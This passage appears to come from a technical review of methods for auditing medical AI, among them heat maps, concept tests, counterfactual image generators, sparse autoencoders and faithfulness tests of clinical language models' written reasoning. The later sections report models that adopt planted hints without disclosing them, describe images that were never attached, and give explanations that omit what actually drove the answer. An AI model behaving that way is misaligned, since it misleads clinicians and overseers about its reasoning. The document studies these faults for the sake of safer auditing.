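Jaheen's mammography study evaluated Grad-CAM on 1,345 images with cancer from 751 patients. The strongest point on the heat map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of non-dense breasts but only 44% of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Part of the gap arose because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as specks of calcium, which the maps located poorly. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the gap from 14 to about eight percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number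 of tests.

Jaheen then tested the networks without heat maps. The test filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue and compared how far the score fell with the drop after filling in similar areas elsewhere. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have accurately shown that the network was not using it. A radiologist would want to know this, but could not tell from the map alone.

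### Warnings of errors at a new hospital

Hospitals might use heat maps to catch individual mistakes, assuming that the map will highlight an odd place when the network is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this assumption in one of the largest recent studies, with 303,768 decisions per network. They trained the networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so the study had many errors to test the heat maps on.

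For each flagged finding, they calculated how concentrated the map was on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. They then checked how well this measure separated correct flags from false alarms, and compared it with the network's own confidence (how far the score was above the threshold). For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the results were:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
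|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest point inside the radiologists' outline or box | 49% | 54% | 33% |
| AUC for separating correct flags from false alarms: confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| The same AUC: concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

At NIH and Stanford, the heat map predicted errors no better than chance. It was informative in Hanoi, but adding it to a warning system tuned at NIH made the system worse there. At NIH, after accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors, so the system treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Across all sites and both networks, the data ruled out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 from adding the map to a system tuned at NIH.

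Keeping only the most confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps cut it to 50%.

The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps explain this. In a network that averages its last grid and then applies one linear layer, as this one did, the values in the full map before step 4 add up to the finding's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where in the image the score came from, but it is not separate evidence that the score is right. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map also falls on the chest.

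The study's measure of plausibility was crude. It would count a map on the wrong lung as well placed, while a radiologist might notice the mistake. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the false alarms in that data were probably real findings. But several radiologists agreed on the labels at both external sites, and the maps added nothing useful there either.

### Location and reason

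Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the network's evidence is. Suppose a network has learned to score pneumonia by the average brightness of the lungs, because sicker patients in its training data had their X-rays taken on a portable machine that produced paler images:

f(x) = (w/n) × Σᵢ xᵢ

Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of the n lung pixels multiplied by a positive weight w. The plain gradient is w/n at every lung pixel, so its map covers the lungs evenly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel w × xᵢ/n, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, so the brightest pixels get the most colour. Pneumonia shows up as white patches, so this map will highlight a patch of pneumonia, just where a radiologist would look. But the network would give the same score if the patch's extra brightness were spread over both lungs. The attributions are correct,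 but the reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that the network recognises the patch.

Texture, exposure and disease can all occupy the same region of an image, as can two different diseases. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospital centres, a dataset that avoided the worst faults of the early collections. The models matched radiologists on British patients but routinely failed when other lung conditions complicated the diagnosis. A network that mistakes bacterial pneumonia for COVID-19 could produce a heat map that highlights the infected lung, and the highlighted position would not reveal the error.

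Some cues have no particular location. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can infer patients' recorded race from X-rays, and heat maps did not explain how. Race gives a reader no distinct object to question, unlike the letter that heat maps highlighted for the COVID-19 detectors. A diagnostic network could use the same racial information if race predicts the label in its training data, for example because some groups had less access to care. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) cites Gichoya's work and notes that demographic shortcuts can be diffuse and hard to tie to consistent regions.

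Achara and colleagues look for shortcuts by comparing heat maps from three networks. The first is the diagnostic network under audit, the second predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex, and the third makes the same diagnosis but was trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. If the audited network's map resembles the attribute network's map in ways that the balanced network's map does not explain, the audited network may be using a shortcut. They group the images by the pattern of overlap because a single average map could hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. The groups had different error rates on data sets that included chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides, so an auditor could use the groups to decide which images to inspect first.

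The auditor must still name the attribute in advance and have it recorded for enough patients to train a network on it. Overlap in location is also only indirect evidence, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. A network that predicts sex and one that detects an enlarged heart might both depend on the heart's outline.

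## Concept tests, altered images and a network's internal features

A heat map that covers both a collapsed lung and its chest tube does not show which one the network is using. A concept test can help find out by measuring how the network responds to a concept, a property that people can name, such as "chest tube". Other methods, which edit the image or analyse the network's internal activity, can work without a list of properties to test.

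### Testing a concept that someone has named

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For any image, a layer of a network computes a set of numbers, its activations, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. TCAV looks for a direction in that space that corresponds to the concept. To find out whether a network uses chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, an auditor would:

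1. Collect X-rays that show a chest tube, and a random set of other X-rays.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations in one layer, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the chest tubes.
3. For each X-ray of a collapsed lung, calculate how fast the network's score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
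4. Count the share of these X-rays for which the score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random sets, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if its score does not differ reliably from 0.5.

As a formula:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = share of X-rays in the class with S(x) > 0

Here a(x) stands for the activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. Step 5 is necessary because the software will fit a boundary even between two random sets of images, and the resulting direction doesn't represent a concept.

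Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that classified photographs with captions written on them. They varied how often the captions were correct, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. When 50 people looked at heat maps for two of the networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

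The medical test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This fits the network's tendency to grade mild disease as moderate, and a doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. TCAV helped to explain this fault, but ordinary test results had already shown it, and the signs came from doctors' own criteria.

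TCAV's main limitation is that somebody has to name the concept first, so it would not reveal a pattern as unexpected as the one for chest pain in the pneumonia data. The vector can also represent something other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits. Most X-rays with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, so a vector for "chest tube" may partly represent the collapsed lung. An auditor can reduce this problem by replacing the random X-rays in step 1 with X-rays that show a collapsed lung but no tube.

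The score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every prediction by a tiny amount gets the maximum score of 1. DeGrave (2024) decided against using TCAV in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* because of several doubts about its validity, including its assumption that a single direction represents each concept well.

An auditor with no concept to test could look at the training cases instead. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to black-box models in 2017, estimate how much the error on one patient would change if a given case z had been absent from the training data:

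change in error ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(patient)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a case, the gradients show how that error changes with the model's weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and n is the number of training cases. The formula ranks all the cases without retraining the model, though it is only a rough approximation for deep networks. For an asthmatic with a low predicted risk of death, the top-ranked cases might be asthmatics who survived pneumonia. The auditor would still have to notice what these patients have in common and work out that treatment had saved them. In a later study of models with planted flaws, neither TCAV nor rankings of training cases reliably exposed a flaw that the user did not already suspect.

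### Editing an image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is a real image altered to see how the prediction changes. If a network stops predicting "collapsed lung" when an editor removes only the chest tube from an X-ray, its prediction depends on the tube. A person has to think of the tube before removing it by hand, but a generative model can produce changes that nobody has thought of.

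The generator in the COVID-19 study learned without reference to any detector. A method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration instead trains the generator against the classifier under audit. The training has three goals:

- The altered image should look real to a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.
- The classifier's output for the altered image should match a chosen target, such as a 5% or 95% probability of melanoma.
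- The generator should be able to turn the altered image back into something close to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three errors:

total error = realism error + λ × reconstruction error + target error

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues modified this method to audit skin-cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, whose journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that had received the same prediction. This rewarded the generator for copying anything common in those images, whether or not the classifier used it. The modified discriminator compares altered images with real images regardless of their predictions,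 so training is less likely to reward irrelevant changes.

The researchers also reduced λ from the recommended 100 to 3 to make the alterations visible, because doctors were going to describe them. But smaller changes, perhaps invisible ones, may also flip a prediction.

### An audit of five melanoma classifiers

The audit covered two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and three classifiers from research. DeepDerm is a copy of a well-known classifier whose developers described its performance as "dermatologist-level". ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version has European approval. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of a competition winner. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, none of which were in their training data.

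DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two kinds of image: ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator took between a week and a month to train. For each of 192 real images and each classifier, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They noted which image looked more like melanoma and what differed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs each, and after that could choose from a list based on those descriptions or add new ones. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

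Darkening of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, which is reassuring because dermatologists also look for it. Several other differences were more worrying:

| Difference | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin, in photographs | Towards melanoma |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
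| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

The pinkness often covered the whole image, which suggested that the lighting or the camera's colour balance caused it. The researchers tested the effect of colour by shifting the colours of all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images. In pinker images, DeepDerm's predictions moved towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, as the generated images had indicated. They tested only colour this way because existing techniques could not reliably change most other attributes in isolation.

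This is one of the better examples of an explanation revealing patterns nobody was looking for. The researchers describe the effects of skin texture and colour balance as previously unreported. Earlier tests had shown that skin classifiers perform worse on dark skin, but the dermatologists noticed the effect of darker surrounding skin without being asked about it. This effect was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

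The audit could not establish whether skin tone or lighting caused that effect, because a generator may change both together. Either could harm patients with darker skin. A classifier that responds to skin tone may give them more false alarms, and one that responds to lighting may still affect them because manufacturers have often tuned cameras for light skin.

The audit may have missed some cues. People can notice a cue only if the generator can draw it, and the original version of the method reproduced fine details such as hair poorly. The audit also excluded images with visible flaws and images for which at least one of the five generators failed to flip the prediction. Features that rarely appear in the images, such as adhesive patches, had little chance of showing up.

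The dermatologists could also report only what they could see. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. DeGrave suggests that networks may rely partly on attributes people struggle to recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also calls for methods that can detect shortcuts invisible to people.

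Better generators would help with fine detail. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmology experts could hardly tell real retinal images from those made by a diffusion model, a newer type of generator. But a realistic generator may also reproduce findings that occur together in sick patients. If it adds an enlarged heart whenever it adds fluid around the lungs, the reader cannot tell which change affected the prediction.

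### Splitting a layer's activity into features

A network can represent more properties than a layer has units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that describes a layer's activations as the sum of a few features from a much longer list. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained one on MedCLIP, a model that had learned from chest X-rays and their reports. It uses these formulas:

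z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

training error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The encoder turns the layer's 512 activations, x, into 8,192 feature values, z. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b and c are constants that the autoencoder learns. The decoder multiplies each feature value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The first part of the training error measures how far x̂ is from x. The second part, the sparsity penalty, grows with the feature values and pushes most of them to zero. On average, about 16 of the 8,192 features were active per X-ray.

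The features come without names, so Renzulli and colleagues showed MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, the X-rays that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to name what they had in common. To check each name, they gave MedGemma an equal mix of images that did and did not activate the feature, and asked which ones fitted the name. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. MedGemma was right more than 70% of the time for 21 different names, and 82% of the time for the best one. Without the autoencoder, only two names passed 70%.

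A name describes what activates a feature, but does not show that the feature affects a prediction. To test that, an analyst can switch the feature off by subtracting its contribution from the activations, then run the rest of the network:

x_new = x − zᵢ × (direction of feature i)

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used this technique to study why medical models change their answers when a doctor rewords a question. Across nine models and three collections of X-rays, between 3% and 37% of rewordings changed the answer. They examined 158 such changes in a small version of MedGemma and found one feature, number 3818, whose activation often differed sharply between the two wordings. It was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and nearly inactive for "Can you see X?". "Any evidence of X here?" also barely activated it, so it was not merely detecting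 the word "evidence". When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

Removing the feature's change between the two wordings undid an average of 44.8% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off a random feature had no effect. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the fault, but other features clearly contribute too, and the study examined only one layer of one model. The rewording test had already exposed the fault, and using an autoencoder then revealed a partial cause, the formality of the question. A simpler remedy, rewriting every question in one standard form, reduced the share of changed answers to 12.4% with a smaller loss of accuracy.

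Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two general-purpose language models for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. The strongest feature in each model responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When the researchers increased this feature, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, although the models' stated reasons never mentioned race. Increasing a feature for white patients had little effect.

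These interventions show that the feature can change a prediction, but not how much it affects predictions for ordinary notes, because the researchers strengthened it deliberately. They had also suspected racial bias from the start and used the autoencoder to find the specific associations. In a simple task, switching the feature off reduced the share of invented patients with cocaine abuse whom one model described as Black from 88% to 46%. The results were weaker in more realistic clinical tasks.

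### Ten features and the unexplained remainder

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, a Stanford-led study, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two image models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. The best reconstruction explained 94.1% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations. A classifier using only ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC on anatomical tasks.

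The second figure overstates how much performance the ten features recovered, because it is measured from an AUC of 0 rather than from chance, which is 0.5. BiomedParse's original AUC was 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80, but guessing would also count as recovering 55%. Measured from chance, the ten features kept about 73% of the model's performance. The same calculation gives about 61% for DINOv3.

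A high R² is also weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained version of BiomedParse with random weights, and R² still reached 0.915. The AUC for this version was only 0.61 to 0.65, so the classification results are more informative than R². Even the best autoencoders lost some useful information, and the AUC fell to about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3.

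The lost part could be important for a safety audit. The training error depends on the size of the missing activations, not on how much a diagnosis depends on them. A hospital's marker might change the activations only slightly but the diagnosis a lot, and the autoencoder could leave it out with little increase in training error. An auditor can check for this by feeding the reconstructed activations back into the network and looking for patients whose predictions change. Such changes would show that something is missing but wouldn't identify it.

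The study could not have found a harmful pattern in diagnosis, because its data covered normal anatomy and excluded diseased cases. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data, so one trained on healthy organs may have no feature for a tumour. They also warn that changing the same feature can have different effects on similar inputs.

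### Misnamed and divided features

The automatic names are often approximate. In the Stanford study, no doctor checked them, but a vision-language model chose the right description from five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. These were the 100 features from each model that seemed easiest to interpret. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so many of them were probably easy to rule out.

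A feature's label can also be right in one setting and useless in another. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. A reviewer looking for medical hazards in a list of labels would have skipped it.

Some of the names in MedSAE combine a disease with its treatment. One feature's name mentions a severe collapsed lung on the right side together with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and it passed the naming test with 73% accuracy. The feature may respond to the lung, the tubes or both, so an auditor could not tell from this whether the model was using the tubes.

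Other features split one concept between them. Four of the 21 feature names in MedSAE describe fluid around the right lung, with small variations. Switching off one of these features might hardly change a prediction because the other three still carry the information. A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one activates instead. For instance, a "chest tube" feature might be inactive in exactly those patients who also have a collapsed lung.

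A longer list of features does not always solve this. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse autoencoders of the kind used in MedSAE, in which each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. They prove that requiring a set of features to be active together can never isolate a concept if other cases lie between its examples. This problem is especially likely with concepts nested inside broader ones.

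Reading thousands of features is slow, and AI agents can now do part of it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used agents to sort autoencoder features for chest X-rays and pick out misleading cues. In their data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain. Penalising the network for relying on the misleading cues brought its accuracy on the worst-served group close to the maximum. Earlier studies had already found this chest-drain shortcut by comparing subgroups of patients, as DeGrave recounts.

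Tracing a shortcut through a network's internal parts is also new in medical imaging. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), no earlier study had identified the internal circuit behind a shortcut in a medical vision transformer.

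## Written explanations from clinical language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary prose, so a clinician does not have to interpret a heat map or a list of autoencoder features. Conversational systems already help doctors with basic assessment and specialist diagnosis, as Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. A typical answer names a diagnosis and lists the findings that support it. It is natural to read the list as an account of how the model reached the diagnosis, and researchers often read written reasoning this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation.

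### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text so far. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer. If a user asks for a justification afterwards, the model has already written the answer, so the justification cannot have influenced it.

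Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it matters, because the model still has the question in front of it:

P(answer | question, written reasoning)

A model's answer may depend mainly on its written reasoning, mainly on the question, or on both. Neither the reasoning nor an explanation the model writes is a direct record of the numerical activity in the network's layers. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network had partly used a kind of lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, presumably because people explain addition that way.

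Many current models produce a long reasoning trace and a shorter visible answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full trace. A hospital that uses one of these models therefore usually has only the visible answer to inspect.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

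The standard test of written reasons needs no access to the network:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers and reasons.
2. Change one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the patient's race, the order of the options or a hint from the user.
3. Ask again and count how many answers change.
4. Among the changed answers, count how many of the stated reasons include the detail.

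Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to advise on whether to admit pneumonia patients. An auditor takes 100 invented case notes that begin with phrases such as "a 58-year-old white man" and changes only the word "white" to "Black". The advice changes in 20 cases, and in five of those the model's explanation includes race as a reason.

change rate = 20 / 100 = 20%

admission rate = 5 / 20 = 25%

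changed without admission = 15 / 100 = 15%

The admission rate is calculated from only the 20 cases where the answer changed, because the other 80 show no sign that race mattered, so there was nothing to admit. The rate is imprecise because so few answers changed (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%). Model output is also usually partly random, so the auditor should ask the original question twice. If repeating the question changes six answers, race probably accounts for only about 14 of the 20 changes, and nobody can tell which 14.

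The auditor also has to decide when an explanation counts as disclosing that race influenced the answer. "This 58-year-old Black man has a mild fever" repeats the note without giving race as a reason. A rule that counts any mention of race would include this sentence and overstate how often the model's explanations disclose the influence of race.

### Misleading hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, and the other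 two models' almost never did.

A doctor who reads the explanation sees a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign of where it came from. The model's behavior could be called obedience, since chatbots are trained to go along with their users.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 medical questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One was a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option. The other merely asserted that the option was correct. They tested a small open model (R1-14B), a large open one (gpt-oss-120b) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and checked what the models disclosed on a subset of 1,153 questions:

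| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer left out the fabricated evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer left out the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Share of answers omitting the assertion that had adopted it | 88% | 72% | 61% |

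Multiplying the last two figures for GPT-5.4 gives the share of its visible answers that adopted the assertion without mentioning it, about 53%. Fabricated evidence is easier to catch because a model that relies on it tends to repeat it as a reason, and a doctor can look for it in the patient's record. A bare assertion gives the model nothing to cite. An assertion from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one from the patient raised it by only four.

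The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence much more often than the visible answers did. The two open models left it out of only 2% to 19% of their traces. Earlier reasoning models had acknowledged hints less often on general questions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer models resist some cues better. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position in new questions, never mentioned the pattern, and lost up to 36% in accuracy. When Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test, their three models wrongly chose the favoured position in only 1% or 2% of cases, though the questions may also have been easier. GPT-5.4 was the least suggestible of the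 models that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, but its visible answers were no more open about the cues than those of gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and is the newest model in any of these studies, so a hospital considering a later one would have to run the test itself.

A model can also acknowledge a hint and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colours of shapes in 50 images. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose it 44 times and acknowledged the marks in four of those cases. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times and acknowledged at least one cue in 43 of those cases. The acknowledgement rate rose from 9% to 88% while the model made more errors, so an auditor also needs the change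 rate.

A reasonable objection to all of these tests is that an explanation can leave out a hint and still describe steps that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge earlier work arguing that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But the omission is what matters for a safety audit, because the missing detail may be the harmful one.

### What moves the answer and what the model mentions

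Hints are artificial. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked at the facts already in a medical question. They removed one fact at a time, collected 50 responses to each version, and compared how much each fact affected the answers with how often the explanations cited it:

effect of a fact = D_KL(answers without the fact ‖ answers with the fact)

citation rate = share of explanations that imply the fact mattered

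faithfulness = correlation between effect and citation rate across the facts in a question

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A faithfulness of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effect. On 30 exam questions, all three models scored well below 1: GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals are wide (0.05 to 0.65 for GPT-4o), so the scores don't reliably rank the models.

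One question described a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed, had low blood pressure, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. The model had to choose her long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor might consider her mental state when choosing between outpatient and inpatient care, so the model's reliance on it may be harmless. But a doctor who used the explanations to find out what the advice depended on would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

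In a simpler version of this test, Afolabi and colleagues removed, one at a time, the passages that a model had quoted from the question as its reasons. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the quoted reasons were unfaithful, because a model can use a passage and still reach the same answer without it. For example, a patient with fever, cough and low oxygen still probably has pneumonia if the cough is missing from the note, even if the model used all three. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, so a correct answer is not evidence that its explanation is faithful. Redundant information like the cough may help explain this finding too.

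### Findings from images that nobody supplied

With medical images, the auditor can remove the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind evaluators commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from the missing images leaned towards disease and often included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers noticed no difference between the models' descriptions of missing images and those based on real ones.

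A small text-only model was trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average, using patterns in the wording. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a fluent description of an opacity in the left lung is not evidence that a model detected one. Across six benchmarks, the larger models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, so the images contributed something.

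Consistent answers are not good evidence either. Sadanandan and Behzadan, who traced some of MedGemma's changed answers to the formality of the question, also tested the model with blank images in place of the X-rays. The 27-billion-parameter version changed its answer after rewording 9.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion version. But it gave the same answer 85% of the time when the X-ray was replaced with a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from relying less on the X-ray.

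### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models, mostly small or older ones, on medical exam questions. They made edits such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapping "acute" and "chronic", or altering the patient's age or sex. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the new detail appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time. In 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. For example, when they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

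Keeping the answer was usually defensible. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and did not agree on a clearly different correct answer for any of them. An explanation might also reasonably omit a detail that makes no difference. The remaining 17% or so of cases are more worrying because the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit. Both clinicians judged ten of 75 changed answers harmful, including one in which changing the patient's demographic details made the model treat a sepsis-like illness as non-urgent.

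Xu and colleagues also deleted, shortened or altered the written steps and let the models continue. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. But the models could still read the question and work out the answer again, so this shows only that they did not need the steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve accuracy on these questions, and *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that it often lowers accuracy on medical images.

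Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, got a more favourable result by changing one clinical detail in the reasoning LLaVA-Med or MedGemma had written about a radiology image, so that it implied a different answer. They put the edited text back as if the model had just written it and let the model answer. LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match the edited text in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any clinical facts changed at most 3.3% of answers. Swapping left and right had less effect, changing 17% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 47% of MedGemma's. This is a concern because confusing the sides can lead surgeons to operate on the wrong one.

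However, LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is that it "appears to be enlarged", the answer will almost certainly match the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show where the reasoning came from.

Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B had followed a misleading sentence in the question without mentioning it. They removed the sentence from each question and pasted the opening part of the trace underneath. The more of the trace they included, the more likely the model was to choose the wrong option. The probability of a wrong choice typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence had presented fabricated evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The written reasoning therefore carried the sentence's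 influence without mentioning it. An auditor who tested only whether the answer depended on the reasoning would find that it did, and would miss this influence.

### Using a written rationale in an audit

Written reasons still have uses that don't require them to be faithful. A doctor can check each claim against the patient's record and the guidelines. If the model writes that a patient has no history of asthma but the record lists it, the explanation contains an error that may also have affected the advice. The written reasons might also include a harmful pattern. If the model wrote that asthma made a pneumonia patient safer to send home, a chest physician would object, as the doctors in Pittsburgh did when they saw the rule. The auditor could then remove asthma from the note and see whether the advice changes.

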